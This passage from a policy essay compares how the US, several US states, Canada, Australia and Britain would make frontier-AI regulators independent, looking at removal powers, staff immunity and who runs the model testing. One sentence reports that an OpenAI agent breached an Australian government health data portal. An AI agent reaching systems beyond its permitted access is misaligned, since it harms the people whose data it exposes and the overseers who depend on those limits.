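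Developers give the centre their models by agreement. The centre takes direction from a secretary whose department exists to promote American business, and nothing in its founding texts would prevent the secretary from stopping a test. Its staff have one protection that their British counterparts lack. Under a 1988 law, anyone seeking damages for a federal employee's negligence at work must sue the United States instead of the employee. Employees do not have to prove good faith to be protected, but the law does not cover claims that they violated the Constitution. The government can usually defeat a claim about a matter of judgement, such as how to design a test, so a developer might recover nothing.

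President Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements to a regulator. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump promised to name someone to oversee it. According to Gizmodo, in early October he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The accord has no legal force, so an auditor under it would have no statutory right to see a model, and a company that disliked its auditor could presumably look for another. The President can remove Clayton at will, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* he could also remove the leaders of a federal regulator at will.

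### Why the states have more room

*Trump v. Slaughter* does not bind the states, because the Supreme Court based it on Article II of the federal Constitution, which covers only the federal executive. State constitutions govern state executive power, and most deliberately divide it. For example, voters in 43 states elect their attorney general separately from the governor. A state legislature could therefore create an AI regulator whose members the governor may remove only for cause, if the state's constitution allows it.

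States also have more freedom on jurisdiction, because the federal ban on advisory opinions applies only to federal courts. Massachusetts's constitution, for example, lets the governor and either house of the legislature ask the state's highest court for an opinion on an important question of law. A state with a similar tradition could give a regulator the same right, perhaps by amending its constitution. That would come close to New Zealand's section 13.

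California has used little of this freedom so far. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, whose director serves at the governor's pleasure. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, less than the imagined developer earns in a day. The state constitution makes the Attorney General formally subject to the governor's powers, but voters elect the two separately, so the Attorney General has little reason to obey the governor if he calls about a case. Elections also create a risk, because a political fund backed by AI developers could spend heavily against an attorney general who sued them.

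California also protects public employees from damages over discretionary decisions, even when they abuse their discretion. This general immunity would probably cover an official's judgement about whether an incident was serious, but not a careless leak of a developer's secrets.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, goes further by creating an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services. The office's staff will work alongside people who have supervised banks and insurers for years and are used to questioning wealthy companies. New York law also requires the state to defend employees sued over their official work and to pay any damages, except in cases such as intentional wrongdoing. This is close to the indemnity an AI tester needs. However, the office lacks separate status, because its head answers to the department's superintendent, whom the governor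 appoints with the state senate's consent.

The larger threat to both laws is federal. Congress can override state law in most matters of interstate commerce, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the federal Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An override or a successful challenge could remove the statute that created a state's regulator, even if the state had protected that regulator from the governor.

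### Canada's commissioner and Australia's plan

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger bill but never passed, would have allowed the industry minister to designate a senior official in the minister's own department as AI and Data Commissioner. The commissioner would have helped the minister enforce the act, using whatever powers the minister chose to delegate. The minister, who would have been the commissioner's superior, was also responsible for the growth of Canada's AI industry.

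After much criticism, the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments in late 2023 that would have set out more of the commissioner's functions in the act itself. They would have made it harder to take a case away from the commissioner, but the commissioner would still have worked in the minister's department. The bill died when Canada's parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

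Australia is now closer than the UK to having an AI regulator. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate for one. The announcement followed a June incident in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. OpenAI did not disclose the breach to the Australian authorities until September. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), developers would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation. Breaching these duties would bring "significant penalties".

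*Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported that the government was still drafting the legislation and had not said which models it would cover. The government had also not explained who would appoint the regulator's head. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, would assess the models. Officials of that department would therefore produce the evidence for the regulator's decisions, however independent the regulator itself is.

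The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people who can test these models would come from under the plan. The obvious answer is to use the existing institute. Governments keep choosing this arrangement because they don't want to recruit a second team of scarce specialists.

### Three British proposals on the same columns

Besides the two committees, the campaign organisation Open Rights Group published a plan in September 2026. According to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026), the group wants an authority that is independent of government and industry, accountable to parliament, and able to stop AI systems from being deployed, including in the public sector.

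| Proposal | Who may instruct the regulator | Who can dismiss its head | Staff immunity | Who settles its jurisdiction | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Described only as independent | None found | None found | Parliament sets risk levels in a new bill | None found |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Ministers set the acceptable risk | None found | None found | None found | None found |
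| Open Rights Group | Neither government nor industry | None found | None found | None found | "Adequately funded", but no source found |

Empty columns are normal at this stage because campaigners and committees leave details to drafters. They still matter, because a government can use the details to weaken a regulator without appearing to. A bill could satisfy the human rights committee's headline recommendation just by calling the new body independent. British judges would then have to work out what "independent" forbids, without the EU rulings that gave the word legal force in Germany.

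Open Rights Group is the most explicit of the three about whom the regulator needs protection from, with good reason, because an authority that oversees the government's own use of AI will antagonize people in every department that buys AI. The business committee's regulator would deal mainly with developers, most of them foreign, so its conflicts with ministers would more often be over investment and diplomacy.

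A fourth suggestion is to give the job to the AI Security Institute. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece by a supporter of a ban on superintelligence, calls the Institute "well positioned to become the regulator of choice" because of its expertise. The business committee valued that expertise just as highly but reached the opposite conclusion. Developers currently share models and concerns with the Institute, which cannot punish them, and they might share less if it could.

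That argument is strong while access is voluntary, but it weakens once a statute lets the regulator demand a model, because the developer then has to hand it over whatever it thinks of the testers. Developers would still be less candid about things nobody knows to ask for, and a protected channel for whistleblowers, which the committee also recommends, could make up for only part of that loss.

Separation has its own drawback if the statute protects the regulator but not the Institute. In the test described earlier, 12 of 40 unskilled people broke into the simulated power grid. If the Institute ran that test for a regulator with a perfect no-direction rule, the minister could not direct the regulator, but could ask the Institute's head, who has no security of tenure, whether 40 attempts were enough and whether the team might repeat them before reporting. The developer's launch date would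 pass while the regulator waited for evidence. A bill on the committee's lines could prevent this by extending the no-direction rule and the immunity to anyone who tests for the regulator, and by letting the regulator see the raw results as soon as the testers have them.
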